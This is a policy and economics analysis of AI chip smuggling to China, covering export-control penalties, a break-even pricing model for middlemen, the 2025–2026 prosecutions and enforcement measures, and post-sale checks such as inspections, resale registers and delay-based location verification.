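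Sun's case also shows what an accused middleman can lose before sentencing. He is awaiting sentencing in home detention in New York, and two accounts at a Taiwanese bank are frozen. Other middlemen may lose access to their banks without being charged. Morrison Foerster advises banks to watch for payers who don't match the listed customer, and for new companies that start making large cross-border payments soon after a rule change. Several companies in the American cases would have matched that description.

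Some middlemen lose far more than others when a supplier cuts them off. When Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, it threatened a business with paying customers and billions of dollars of equipment. A front company has no such business to protect. According to Grunewald and Fist, its owner can set up another online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars.

Nvidia doesn't support smuggled hardware, so a vendor in China who offers a warranty has to find spare parts himself. If he offers no warranty, the buyer takes on the risk that the server fails and should pay less for it.

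### Penalties and legal tests

Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for export controls, a criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Commerce Department can also impose a civil fine without a criminal conviction. The maximum for each violation is a flat amount or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The statute set the flat amount at $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Penalty Amounts Increased for Import, Export, FTZ, Other Violations*. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* (2026) explains that it stayed there in 2026 because a government shutdown had delayed the price data needed for the annual increase.

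For AI servers, the civil maximum is usually twice the transaction's value rather than the flat amount. Doubling the value gives the higher figure for any transaction above about $187,000, and one eight-chip server costs more than that. For the 27 servers that Greg Lui allegedly bought for $7.6 million, the maximum would be more than $15 million.

On top of any fines, a person convicted under the statute forfeits the goods, any property used in the violation and the gross proceeds. A middleman who sold a server for $600,000 and made $50,000 on it would therefore owe the whole $600,000. The department can also bar him from exporting anything for up to ten years, and can extend the ban to companies connected with him. Prosecutors often add charges under other laws. For smuggling, a court could fine Hao Global up to twice its gross gain, according to Fox 4's *Feds say Houston-linked ‘Operation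 Gatekeeper’ broke $160M A.I. chip smuggling pipeline*.

The penalty a middleman faces depends on what prosecutors can prove about his state of mind. An exporter who ships without the required licence can owe a civil fine even for an honest mistake. The statute also forbids anyone to buy, store, transport, finance or forward an item "with knowledge" that a violation has occurred or is about to occur, which covers warehouses, forwarders and lenders who never export anything themselves. ThinkSet's *AI Infrastructure* (2025) explains that knowledge under the regulations includes "an awareness of a high probability", so a forwarder may have knowledge even if nobody told him the destination.

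To convict someone under the statute, prosecutors must show that he acted "willfully", which courts generally take to mean that he knew his conduct was unlawful, though not necessarily which rule it broke. A warehouse owner who overlooks several red flags might therefore owe a civil fine, while one who has his staff replace the labels before a crate goes to Hong Kong risks prison. BIS handles civil cases and the Justice Department handles criminal ones, often in parallel. Even before either brings a case, a company may have to answer subpoenas, make employees available for interviews and let investigators copy data from its computers.

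Actual sentences can be far below the maximum, as with the year and a day that Clough reported. In an older case involving other kinds of chips, a court sentenced Shih, an electrical engineer, to more than five years in prison, while his associate, who had pleaded guilty to smuggling, got 18 months' probation and a $5,000 fine, according to the Justice Department. Courts have sentenced too few AI chip smugglers for an average to mean much, and the maximum is a poor guide to what a middleman can expect.

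### Texas, Kuala Lumpur and Shenzhen

The reseller in Texas who asks his customer no questions could face almost all of these penalties. American agents can arrest him at home, seize his stock and freeze his accounts. If he also has lawful customers abroad, a ten-year export ban could close his business.

A broker in Kuala Lumpur who sends a server on to Shenzhen without a licence breaks the same American law, but American agents can't arrest him there on their own. They need Malaysia's help, or must wait until he travels to a country that will hand him over. In the meantime his risks are mostly commercial. Suppliers can refuse to deal with him, the Commerce Department can put his company on the Entity List, and a bank that depends on access to dollars may drop him as a customer. He may also face local charges, as the men accused of deceiving server suppliers in Singapore do.

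A vendor in Shenzhen who buys servers after they have crossed the border mainly risks his own money. Reselling them is not illegal in China, and Grunewald and Fist note that Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate there. An American indictment would trouble him only if he travelled or kept assets abroad. The most he is likely to lose is a deposit on servers that never arrive, or the money he paid for a batch that doesn't work.

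Most of the pay for legal risk should therefore go to the people who handle the goods before they reach China. A scheme's organiser can save money by giving the legally riskiest jobs to people American prosecutors can't reach, but someone still has to satisfy the supplier. In the Keelung case, that person allegedly worked for Nvidia in Taiwan, where local prosecutors could charge him.

### The break-even price

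The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from other uses of his time and money. The expected gain falls when the chance or severity of punishment rises. Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman applied this reasoning to the drug trade in *Risks and Prices* (1986). Dealers want payment for the risk of arrest, imprisonment and lost drugs, so enforcement raises prices much as a tax does. But when a buyer pays more because a smuggler fears prison, most of the extra money goes to the smuggler rather than the government.

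A simple model shows how this works for one server. Suppose a middleman pays C for it and T for transport, storage and paperwork. With probability p he loses the server and pays a penalty F, and otherwise he sells it for a price P. He spends C and T in both cases, so on average he breaks even when

(1 − p) × P = C + T + pF

which gives

P = (C + T + pF) / (1 − p).

In this illustrative example, the server costs $550,000, handling costs $30,000 and the penalty is $1 million, slightly below the civil maximum of $1.1 million for a purchase of that size. The last column leaves out the penalty to approximate the position of a middleman who can lose his goods but whom no court can reach.

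| Chance of loss | Break-even price | Break-even price without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $580,000 | $580,000 |
| 2% | $612,000 | $592,000 |
| 5% | $663,000 | $611,000 |
| 10% | $756,000 | $644,000 |
| 15% | $859,000 | $682,000 |
| 21% | $1,000,000 | $734,000 |

A 2% chance of loss adds about $32,000 to the cost of a delivered server. A 15% chance adds $279,000, of which about $102,000 covers lost servers and the rest covers penalties. If the server sells for $1 million, the middleman makes money on average until the chance of loss reaches 21%.

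Grunewald and Fist estimated that the profits from three reported smuggling cases in 2024 exceeded BIS's entire $55 million enforcement budget for the year. That makes it doubtful that the trade as a whole is "a losing proposition — legally, economically and technically", as Nvidia described smuggling after Lui's arrest, according to NDTV Profit. The description may be true for the people agents catch.

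Seizures should matter more for AI chips than for cocaine. Cocaine is cheap where smugglers buy it, so replacing a lost load costs little compared with its street price. Reuter and Kleiman used this to explain why intercepting drugs far from the final buyer has little effect on retail prices. An AI server is already expensive when the smuggler buys it. In the example, the purchase makes up more than half of even the $1 million price, so the smuggler loses most of a server's value when officers seize it.

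David Peters, who heads enforcement at BIS, told a House subcommittee in February 2026 that the financial penalties were "not enough to punish and deter bad actors", according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* (2026). In the model, with a 2% chance of loss, doubling the penalty to $2 million raises the break-even price by about $20,000, or 3%. Doubling the chance of loss to 4% instead raises it by about $34,000, because the middleman loses more servers as well as paying more fines. Neither change alone would deter many smugglers.

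Becker pointed out that raising a fine costs the state less than catching more offenders. But a large fine only deters someone who can pay it, and a front company may have almost nothing in its account by the time investigators arrive. Peters had a stronger case for established companies, which have money to lose and can't change their name and start again. Two weeks before he testified, Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, had agreed to pay $252 million over unlicensed exports, a sum he called the statutory maximum.

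The basic formula assumes a middleman is punished only if the server is lost, but punishment can also come after delivery. If q is the chance of paying the penalty F, whether or not the server arrives, the break-even price becomes (C + T + qF) / (1 − p). With a 2% chance of losing the server (p) and a 15% chance of being punished (q), the price is about $745,000. Investigations that lead to punishment after delivery can therefore still make smuggling more expensive.

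A Chinese buyer who pays in advance, as buyers appear to have done in several of the American cases, bears the risk of loss. At a 15% chance of loss, the middleman then needs only $730,000 for each server he tries to deliver, because he keeps the money even if customs officers seize the server. But the buyer gets an average of only 85 servers for every 100 he pays for, so each one that arrives costs him $859,000. That is the same as when the middleman bears the risk, at least if neither side charges extra for uncertainty.

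### Risk premium and scarcity premium

The risk premium is the part of a price that compensates a middleman for the chance of loss or punishment. The price may also include a scarcity premium, which exists because buyers want more servers than smugglers can supply. In an example where a server sells for $1 million and the chance of loss is 2%, the risk premium is $32,000 and the scarcity premium is about $388,000, though the buyer sees only the total price.

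Suppose better enforcement raises the chance of loss from 2% to 15%. The break-even price rises to $859,000, which is still below $1 million, so the middleman can stay in business without raising his price. The risk premium is now $279,000 and the scarcity premium $141,000. Because the price in China stays the same, observers can't tell from it that smuggling has become much more dangerous.

The price of a smuggled server can also rise when smuggling has not become riskier. If Chinese companies start training larger models, or Beijing refuses to admit H200s that Washington has licensed, buyers may bid the price up from $1 million to $1.3 million. A price rise after a wave of arrests therefore doesn't show that the arrests caused it, unless other evidence shows how demand and supply changed at the time.

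A low price is more informative, because sellers who saw a high risk of loss would charge more. If servers costing $580,000 to buy and handle sold for 10% more, the model would imply a chance of loss of no more than about 3.5%, and less if scarcity accounted for part of the markup. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 were not substantially more expensive than chips bought lawfully in the United States. Unless the smugglers bought their chips unusually cheaply, they seem to have expected few losses that year.

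### When buyers pay for the added risk

When many middlemen compete and each could supply more servers at about the same cost, they pass the full cost of added risk on to buyers. Competition has already pushed the price down to break-even, so a middleman who didn't raise his price after a crackdown would lose money. In the example, a rise in the chance of loss from 2% to 15% would make each server about $247,000 more expensive. Some Chinese buyers would drop out, and the rest would pay the full increase.

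They pass on only part of it when buyers have good alternatives or when some middlemen would keep trading for less. Economists describe this with elasticities, which measure the percentage change in the quantity supplied or demanded when the price changes by 1%. For a small cost increase, the share that reaches the buyer is

supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

counting the demand elasticity as a positive number. If a 1% higher price brings out 2% more smuggled servers and drives away 1% of demand, buyers pay two-thirds of the added cost and middlemen absorb the rest.

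Nobody has measured these elasticities for smuggled chips, but buyers' alternatives give some clues. A Chinese company that can rent computing power in Malaysia or make do with domestic chips won't pay much more for a smuggled server, so middlemen have to absorb more of the risk. If the November 2026 rule closes off much of the rental market, those companies will have fewer alternatives, and middlemen will find it easier to charge them for the risk.

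When the number of servers is fixed and the price is already well above the break-even level, supply elasticity is zero and middlemen pass none of the added risk on to buyers. The risk reduces their profits instead, as in the example where the price stays at $1 million. This may describe a period when dealers can get only a limited number of new chips and sell every one.

If the risk keeps rising, however, some middlemen will quit and fewer servers will reach China. With fewer competitors, the remaining sellers can then raise their prices, possibly by more than enough to cover their added risk. A crackdown could therefore increase the profits of the smugglers who survive it, which may attract new ones.

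### Where the model can mislead

The model treats F as an amount of money, but the penalty people fear most is probably prison. A 28-year-old with a family and a 60-year-old with savings might value a year in prison very differently, and neither can buy insurance against it, so an outside analyst has no market price from which to estimate F. The analyst could calculate how large F would have to be to explain a given chip price, but the result depends on the chance of loss, which is also unknown.

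A middleman can also spread the risk of prison over all the servers he ships. Suppose he would pay $2 million to avoid the sentence he'd expect if convicted, and he puts the chance of receiving it at 10%. His expected loss is $200,000. He has to add all of that to the price if he ships one server, but a trivial $200 each if he ships 1,000. The threat of prison therefore adds much less to the price of a server in a large scheme, like the one prosecutors allege against Lui, than in a small one. Fines and forfeiture grow with the value of the goods, so large operators can't spread them out in the same way.

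Punishment also comes late. Sun's sentencing will come nearly four years after his scheme began. A middleman who can earn 15% a year on his money would treat a $1 million penalty three years away as about $658,000 today. That lowers the break-even price at a 15% chance of loss from $859,000 to $798,000. A smuggler who badly needs money now will discount the future more steeply.

Becker's argument requires only that people respond to the risks they believe they face, and smugglers may misjudge those risks. Zheng allegedly thought that nobody could use his conversations as evidence. Most middlemen can judge only from their own deals and those of people they know, which tend to be deals that succeeded. Official numbers may also make the risk seem low. The American government said it had charged 17 people in six semiconductor-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according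 to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*. That number looks small beside a trade in hundreds of thousands of chips, but it leaves out investigations that haven't yet produced charges.

Prices follow the risk that middlemen perceive, so a well-publicised arrest could raise prices for a while even if the true chance of loss hadn't changed. Better inspections wouldn't affect prices until middlemen heard about them or began to lose servers.

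An operator's size also affects how much he charges for risk. Someone with one server in transit and a 15% chance of losing it will either be paid or be ruined, so he will probably want more than the break-even price. Someone who sends 100 servers by separate routes at the same risk will lose about 15, and rarely more than 22, so he can treat the losses as a running cost and undercut the smaller dealer. A rise in risk may therefore push the trade towards large operators and raise the price by less than small operators would want.

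That advantage depends on the shipments being independent. Once agents know who is behind an order, as they must have by the later Janford shipments, the average chance of loss no longer applies to the next shipment. An operator who sends 100 servers through a single front company has spread his risk much less than he thinks, because one suspicious bank or failed inspection can expose all 100.

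## How governments and suppliers tightened enforcement in 2025 and 2026

In the break-even model, a middleman risks losing a server in transit, being penalized later, and finding no one willing to sell him another. Governments and suppliers raised all three risks in 2025 and 2026, though they did more to penalize middlemen and cut off their supply than to stop shipments.

### Warning signs for sellers

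On 13 May 2025, BIS issued guidance that gave sellers of AI chips 11 red flags and seven checks to make on new customers. Besides covering ownership, paperwork and power supply, BIS asked sellers to be wary of customers that had bought no advanced chips before October 2022, and of earlier buyers whose purchases had grown significantly since. It also asked for extra scrutiny of data centres able to run at least 10 megawatts of AI servers, or about 1,000 machines at 10 kilowatts each.

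The two flags about buying history apply to many honest companies. Demand for AI chips took off after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so most firms that rent out AI computing power either started or grew quickly after BIS's cut-off date. But BIS listed growth as a reason to ask questions, not to refuse the sale.

The BIS guidance added no licence requirement, and it affects middlemen mainly through their suppliers. A supplier can't easily claim ignorance of a warning sign that BIS has published, so it has more reason to refuse a doubtful order. Detection may also improve slightly, because buyers' answers to suppliers' questions leave a record.

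On the same day, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's licensing scheme due to take effect that week. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), exports to countries in the scheme's middle tier would have needed licences, with a presumption of approval. Malaysia would have been in that tier. Instead, Malaysian buyers faced more questions from sellers, and BIS did not require licences for Malaysia until 18 months later.

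The cancellation also left exporters unsure whether an older license requirement still applied to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that it did, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A seller who shipped to a Chinese group's Singapore subsidiary in the meantime could argue that he had misunderstood the law, but that argument is much weaker for later sales.

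### Six prosecutions in 14 months

The Commerce and Justice departments count 17 defendants in six investigations, which matches the public cases since August 2025 if Hao Global, Alan Hao Hsu's company, is included as a defendant. EconoTimes counts 14 defendants in five cases, which matches the public record without ALX Solutions.

| Case | Period of alleged conduct | Charges public | Defendants | Value |
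|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 to July 2025 | August 2025 | 2 people | Tens of millions of dollars |
| Janford Realtor | September 2023 to November 2025 | November 2025 | 4 people | $3.9m received from China |
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 to May 2025 (Hsu's exports) | December 2025 | 3 people, 1 company | At least $160m, including attempts |
| Supermicro | 2024 to 2025 | March 2026 | 3 people | $2.5bn bought; at least $510m allegedly diverted in spring 2025 |
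| Zheng, Kelly and English | From May 2023 | March 2026 | 3 people | $170m ordered, none obtained |
| Earthmade | 2023 to 2024 | October 2026 | 1 person | Over $300m |

Hsu, Hao Global and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun have pleaded guilty, and a court has sentenced a man who is probably one of the ALX defendants. The other cases should be read as allegations. Excluding the servers that Zheng's group never obtained, the values add up to about $3 billion if all of Company-1's purchases count, but about $1 billion if only the $510 million counts. The departments' claim of "billions of dollars" of smuggled semiconductors therefore relies heavily on the Company-1 case.

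The time authorities took to act varied widely. They arrested the owners of ALX within weeks of the last alleged export, but nearly three years after the first. Hsu pleaded guilty five months after his scheme ended. In the Zheng case, more than two years passed between the collapse of the orders and the first arrest, even though suppliers had alerted law enforcement. Agents arrested Greg Lui at least 21 months after the shipments in his indictment. By then, buyers would have had years of use from servers that reached China in 2023.

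Prosecutions like these mostly raise the chance of a penalty after delivery, which the break-even model treats separately from the chance of losing the server. The main exceptions are the Janford case, in which agents stopped two shipments, and the Gatekeeper investigation, which included seizures.

One prosecution can also lead to another, because Sun's plea agreement requires him to provide information if asked. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reports that prosecutors have also demanded information from Nvidia about the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases. They regard the company as a witness, according to unnamed people familiar with the matter. Nvidia's sales records could lead investigators to other buyers, including some whose middlemen think their part in a deal ended years ago. But the Justice Department may close these investigations without charging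 anyone.

### Holds and blacklists

A supplier can hurt a middleman immediately by putting an order on hold, because the middleman may already have paid for the servers or taken money from a Chinese buyer. Supermicro allegedly lifted its holds on Company-1 under pressure from insiders, while the supplier in the Zheng case did not reverse its refusal.

BIS can also stop sales. It can write to a single supplier to require a licence for certain shipments, as it did with Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, and it can temporarily bar a company from receiving American goods. Agents can detain a shipment before it leaves the country. BIS usually keeps its letters private, so outsiders can't tell how many orders for AI servers the letters have stopped.

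Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but other sellers presumably couldn't see that list. The Commerce Department added the company to the public Entity List, which every American exporter has to check, 17 months later. Miller & Chevalier count 143 additions to the Entity List in 2025, for all kinds of goods, and none in the first half of 2026.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 15 November 2026 that his department had delayed despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Investigators sometimes have good reason to delay a listing, because it alerts the suspects, but this company had known about the investigation since the inspection of June 2025.

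### Large settlements over other goods

BIS also reached three large settlements between July 2025 and June 2026, none of which concerned smuggled AI chips. Cadence Design Systems, an American company that makes software for designing chips, agreed to penalties and forfeitures of $140 million and pleaded guilty to unlicensed exports. One customer was an alias of a Chinese military university on the Entity List. Applied Materials settled for $252 million over chipmaking equipment sent to a listed customer through South Korea. Bosch, the German engineering company, paid about $36 million because subsidiaries had supplied sensors and software to the Chinese technology company Huawei.

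The three settlements total $428 million and matter more to sellers than to AI chip smugglers, who bear no direct cost. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" who its customer was, and that it exported to a related company after its own lawyers had found the warning signs. A server maker that overrode its compliance staff would be in a similar position. The Justice Department declined to pursue criminal charges in the Bosch case, citing the company's voluntary disclosure and cooperation, which gives other sellers a reason to report their own mistakes.

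The Commerce Department claims that monetary penalties in export-control cases have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, according to Business Today. The public settlements make this hard to believe. BIS fined Seagate, a maker of hard drives, $300 million in April 2023 over sales to Huawei. Eighteen times that fine alone would be $5.4 billion, more than 12 times the total of the three settlements. The department may have compared shorter periods or counted penalties differently, but unless its method is known, the figure is little help in judging how much riskier smuggling has become.

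### The half-ownership rule

Until September 2025, restrictions on a company on the Entity List did not automatically apply to its legally separate foreign subsidiaries. BIS changed this on 30 September with the Affiliates Rule, which extends the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Stakes held by different listed parties are added together, so 30% held by one listed company and 20% by another would be enough, according to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). The test covers ownership but not control, though a seller might still need to look into a company that a listed firm controls without owning half of it.

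BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year from 10 November 2025, after a trade agreement with China. Beijing in turn suspended its export restrictions on rare earth minerals. On 9 November 2026, the day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, matching the new end date of the trade truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule's text is unchanged and that its requirements will return automatically unless BIS acts again. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) advises exporters that they must still follow up warning signs about ownership.

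The rule would probably change middlemen's access to AI chips only slightly. The licence requirement for advanced chips already covers companies with a Chinese parent, listed or not. Since 19 November it has also covered nearly all non-American buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The rule would add most where a listed company from outside China owns a subsidiary in a country without such a requirement. Megaspeed's subsidiaries, for example, would automatically fall under their parent's restrictions, whereas BIS now has to name each one.

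The change would be larger for sellers. They could no longer rely on searching the government's lists, since a restricted subsidiary might not appear on them. They would have to find out who owns each foreign customer, which is expensive and sometimes impossible when a company is registered where ownership records are closed. BIS has postponed the change twice, which gives sellers little reason to spend the money early.

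### What the transit countries did

Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement before the United States required licences for chip exports there. On 14 July 2025, its trade ministry announced that a strategic trade permit was required to export or transship American high-performance AI chips, or to move them through the country. The ministry relied on a catch-all clause in Malaysian law, which requires anyone who knows or reasonably suspects that an unlisted item will be misused to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping it.

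The permit requirement gives Malaysian officers their own legal grounds to seize the goods and prosecute a broker in Kuala Lumpur, whom American agents can't arrest. But a smuggler who hides the contents of a shipment won't apply for a permit, so officers still need a tip or some other reason to open the crate. They seized 30 AI servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026, though it is unclear whether they relied on the permit requirement.

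In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Malaysian officials could then compare a company's chips with its electricity use, as American officials want sellers to do. The disclosures would help little if officials accepted the company's numbers without visiting it.

Singapore's authorities have continued to rely on domestic offences such as fraud. After BIS announced the new licence requirement, a government spokesperson said that Singapore did "not condone companies using their association with Singapore" to get round foreign laws. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that the government was discussing the measure's details with American officials. A front company's main risk in Singapore therefore still comes from lying to a supplier or to customs.

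Taiwan requires its companies to get a permit before exporting strategic goods to organisations on its blacklist, and it added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC in June 2025. The blacklist does little to stop buyers whose names aren't on it. The charges in Keelung in August 2026 probably did more to increase the risk for middlemen, because the defendants included Nvidia and Supermicro employees accused of helping the smugglers.

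Less is known about Thailand's response, although the country appears in three of the six American cases. The clearest pressure on Thai companies has come from the United States, which now requires licences for chips sent to Thailand and has added Thai firms to the Entity List along with Megaspeed.

The November 2026 rule gives all these governments a reason to do more. When BIS decides on licence applications, it will consider how well a country's export controls work and how far the country cooperates with American enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. An honest data centre in Malaysia could therefore find it harder to buy chips because local officers had failed to stop smugglers. Commerce also said that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might restrict imports from them. It has had little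 time to show whether it would, and import restrictions would be a drastic response to a crime that often begins with an American seller.

### Money, officers and reach

BIS had $55 million for enforcement in 2024. For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, Congress gave it another $44 million for enforcing export controls and protecting sensitive technologies, Miller & Chevalier report. If all of that were added to the 2024 enforcement budget, the total would be nearly $100 million. The increase is about the price of 150 eight-chip H100 servers. BIS has started hiring, particularly agents and officers to work abroad.

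BIS asked for a further $215 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which would more than double the size of its enforcement team and add specialised engineers. Congress has the final say, and it is unclear how much it has granted. Even the full amount would take time to affect smugglers, because BIS has to recruit and train people, and officers posted abroad need the host government's cooperation to inspect anything. BIS also had only a handful of officers in Asia to begin with.

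The new officers will also have more to do, because BIS now has to deal with licence applications for five more countries and with data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Some of the additional money will therefore pay for enforcing new rules, and inspections of ordinary buyers may rise much less than the budget.

More money would not bring foreign middlemen, such as the fugitive Supermicro manager Chang, before American courts. Prosecutors in Los Angeles asked the court to hold Lui without bail because of a "serious risk" that he would flee, according to NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China*. None of the six cases includes charges against a dealer who sells servers inside China. To act against people abroad, the United States depends on foreign police and on measures that cut off supplies without an arrest,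 such as the Entity List.

Investigators may also be unable to prove a case even when they learn of it early. By the start of December 2026, about two years after Commerce began investigating Megaspeed, the Justice Department had announced no charges against the company or Alice Huang. The evidence may be weak, much of it may be in Singapore and Malaysia, or prosecutors may be building a larger case, but a middleman watching from outside would see only the lack of charges.

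### Rewards for informers

In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report export-control violations to BIS. Rewards would come from the fines the government collects, and in larger cases an informer would receive between 10% and 30%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already runs a similar programme for securities fraud.

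Whistleblower rewards seem well suited to smuggling schemes, because forwarders, warehouse workers and bookkeepers often know that something is wrong but earn little from the scheme. If BIS collected a $15 million fine for an order the size of Lui's 27 servers, the reward would be between $1.5 million and $4.5 million, which could be many times what a warehouse worker earns in a year. To reduce the risk of being reported, a middleman would have to pay his helpers more or trust fewer people.

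The weakness of the rewards is that fines would fund them, and front companies often can't pay their fines. The incentive to inform is therefore strongest for employees of established sellers and weakest for people who work with the firms most likely to be fakes. Informers in Shenzhen or Kuala Lumpur would also have to worry about retaliation that American law can't prevent.

The bill does not appear to have become law by the start of December 2026. If both chambers don't pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

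## Checking chips after sale and limiting who may buy them

Checking a customer at the time of sale can't show where a server will end up. A buyer can answer every question truthfully and still sell the machine to a dealer in Shenzhen a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that export controls assume somebody can verify users after the sale and notice diversion through third countries, but provide no way to do either. Sellers have little legal reason to do this themselves, since they aren't liable for later resales unless they knew what the reseller intended, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026).

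Governments can check on chips after the sale, or allow sales only to buyers who are easier to monitor. Checks after the sale rarely stop a shipment, but they make it more likely that someone notices a missing server while the people responsible are still in business. Middlemen therefore have to expect more penalties and fewer repeat orders.

### Inspections

Avellar and Grunewald compare ten checks that they think BIS, exporters or independent auditors could introduce within about a year. Six concern a chip's location. They rated the checks using their own judgement, and they call a check "novel" if nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls.

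| Check | Maturity | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing shipping documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random requests to send back a chip | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
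| Measuring reply delays | Novel | High | Not invasive |

An inspector in a data centre can match serial numbers against a list, check whether the machines work and photograph them. The list is a weak point because BIS's records of what exporters shipped are a running total of past deliveries and do not show what should be in a building today. Its ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs from buyers.

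A single announced visit is weak evidence because the owner has time to prepare for it. At most, it shows that machines matching the description were in the building that day. In the Supermicro case, the defendants allegedly kept dummy servers ready for such visits, and one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check the credentials of the people who receive them and confirm that the machines run. A working chip can also prove its identity with a built-in cryptographic key, which is stronger evidence than a sticker.

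Choosing servers at random makes a visit much more informative. The imaginary company in Johor bought 1,000 servers and sent 300 to Shenzhen. If an inspector draws ten serial numbers at random from the full list and asks to see those machines, the chance that all ten are there is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3%. If the company had diverted only 20 servers, the inspector would miss the diversion about 82% of the time with ten draws and about 36% of the time with 50.

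BIS could apply the same arithmetic without a visit by requesting the return of randomly chosen chips. It would pick a serial number, and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald argue that this would barely disrupt a data centre, citing a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. That figure may not carry over to the newest Blackwell systems, which pack 72 chips into one cabinet. Nobody has tried the method on exported chips, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff.

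Inspections also test only what a company has declared. Avellar and Grunewald note that the International Atomic Energy Agency's heavy reliance on routine visits to facilities in the 1980s contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. BIS has too few officers for frequent visits anyway. Private auditors could do more of the work, but there is no system for accrediting them. The allegedly "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro case is a good reason not to let the seller or the buyer choose the auditor.

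Unannounced visits would be most effective at exposing data-centre companies that divert part of their stock, because they have a building to inspect and a business to lose. Visits would also expose a trading company whose declared customer turns out to be a freight forwarder, but by then the first shipment may have reached China, and the trading company can shut down.

### Notice of resale

Inspectors would know better what to look for if owners had to report every resale. BIS could keep a register of each chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and each new owner would have to enter the change. When a chip turned up in China, investigators could look up its last registered owner and ask what happened.

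Bloomberg recently found Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre with reported links to Alice Huang. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte didn't name the customer. A manufacturer's records normally end with its own sale. A register of owners would also show any later owners who had reported themselves and, where the reports stopped, who should have reported the next sale.

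A register could also add up a buyer's orders when they are spread across several suppliers, as Megaspeed's reportedly were. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has asked Nvidia to disclose which companies buy its chips, to help prevent unauthorised re-exports. Even the government of a transit country therefore seems to lack this information.

The register depends on foreign owners reporting honestly, and Avellar and Grunewald doubt that every country would help enforce this. Smugglers would not report a sale to Shenzhen, but the last registered owner would still have to produce the server or explain its absence. Honest owners might object that a leak would reveal their capacity to competitors. Small resellers would have to do paperwork on every sale, but a reseller in Texas who now asks nothing would at least have to record who bought his servers. The register therefore threatens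 straw buyers and careless resellers more than it threatens a large data-centre company, which could keep its entries in order until someone inspected its site.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification would let a chip's owner prove where it is without a visitor. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its own key and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply takes time t, the chip can be no further away than

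d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. Dividing by two accounts for the journey in both directions.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 kilometres. It could be in a data centre in Johor but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a signal would need more than 17 milliseconds to get there and back even at the speed of light. Signals travel more slowly in optical fibre, where each kilometre of distance adds about 10 microseconds to the round trip, so in practice it would take at least 26 milliseconds.

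A reply after 40 milliseconds is much less useful, because the formula then allows any distance up to 6,000 kilometres. The chip might be in Shenzhen, or in Johor on a slow network. Only a fast reply can prove that the chip is near, so landmarks have to be close to the data centres they check. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the chip software. The upper figure is about the price of 40 AI servers.

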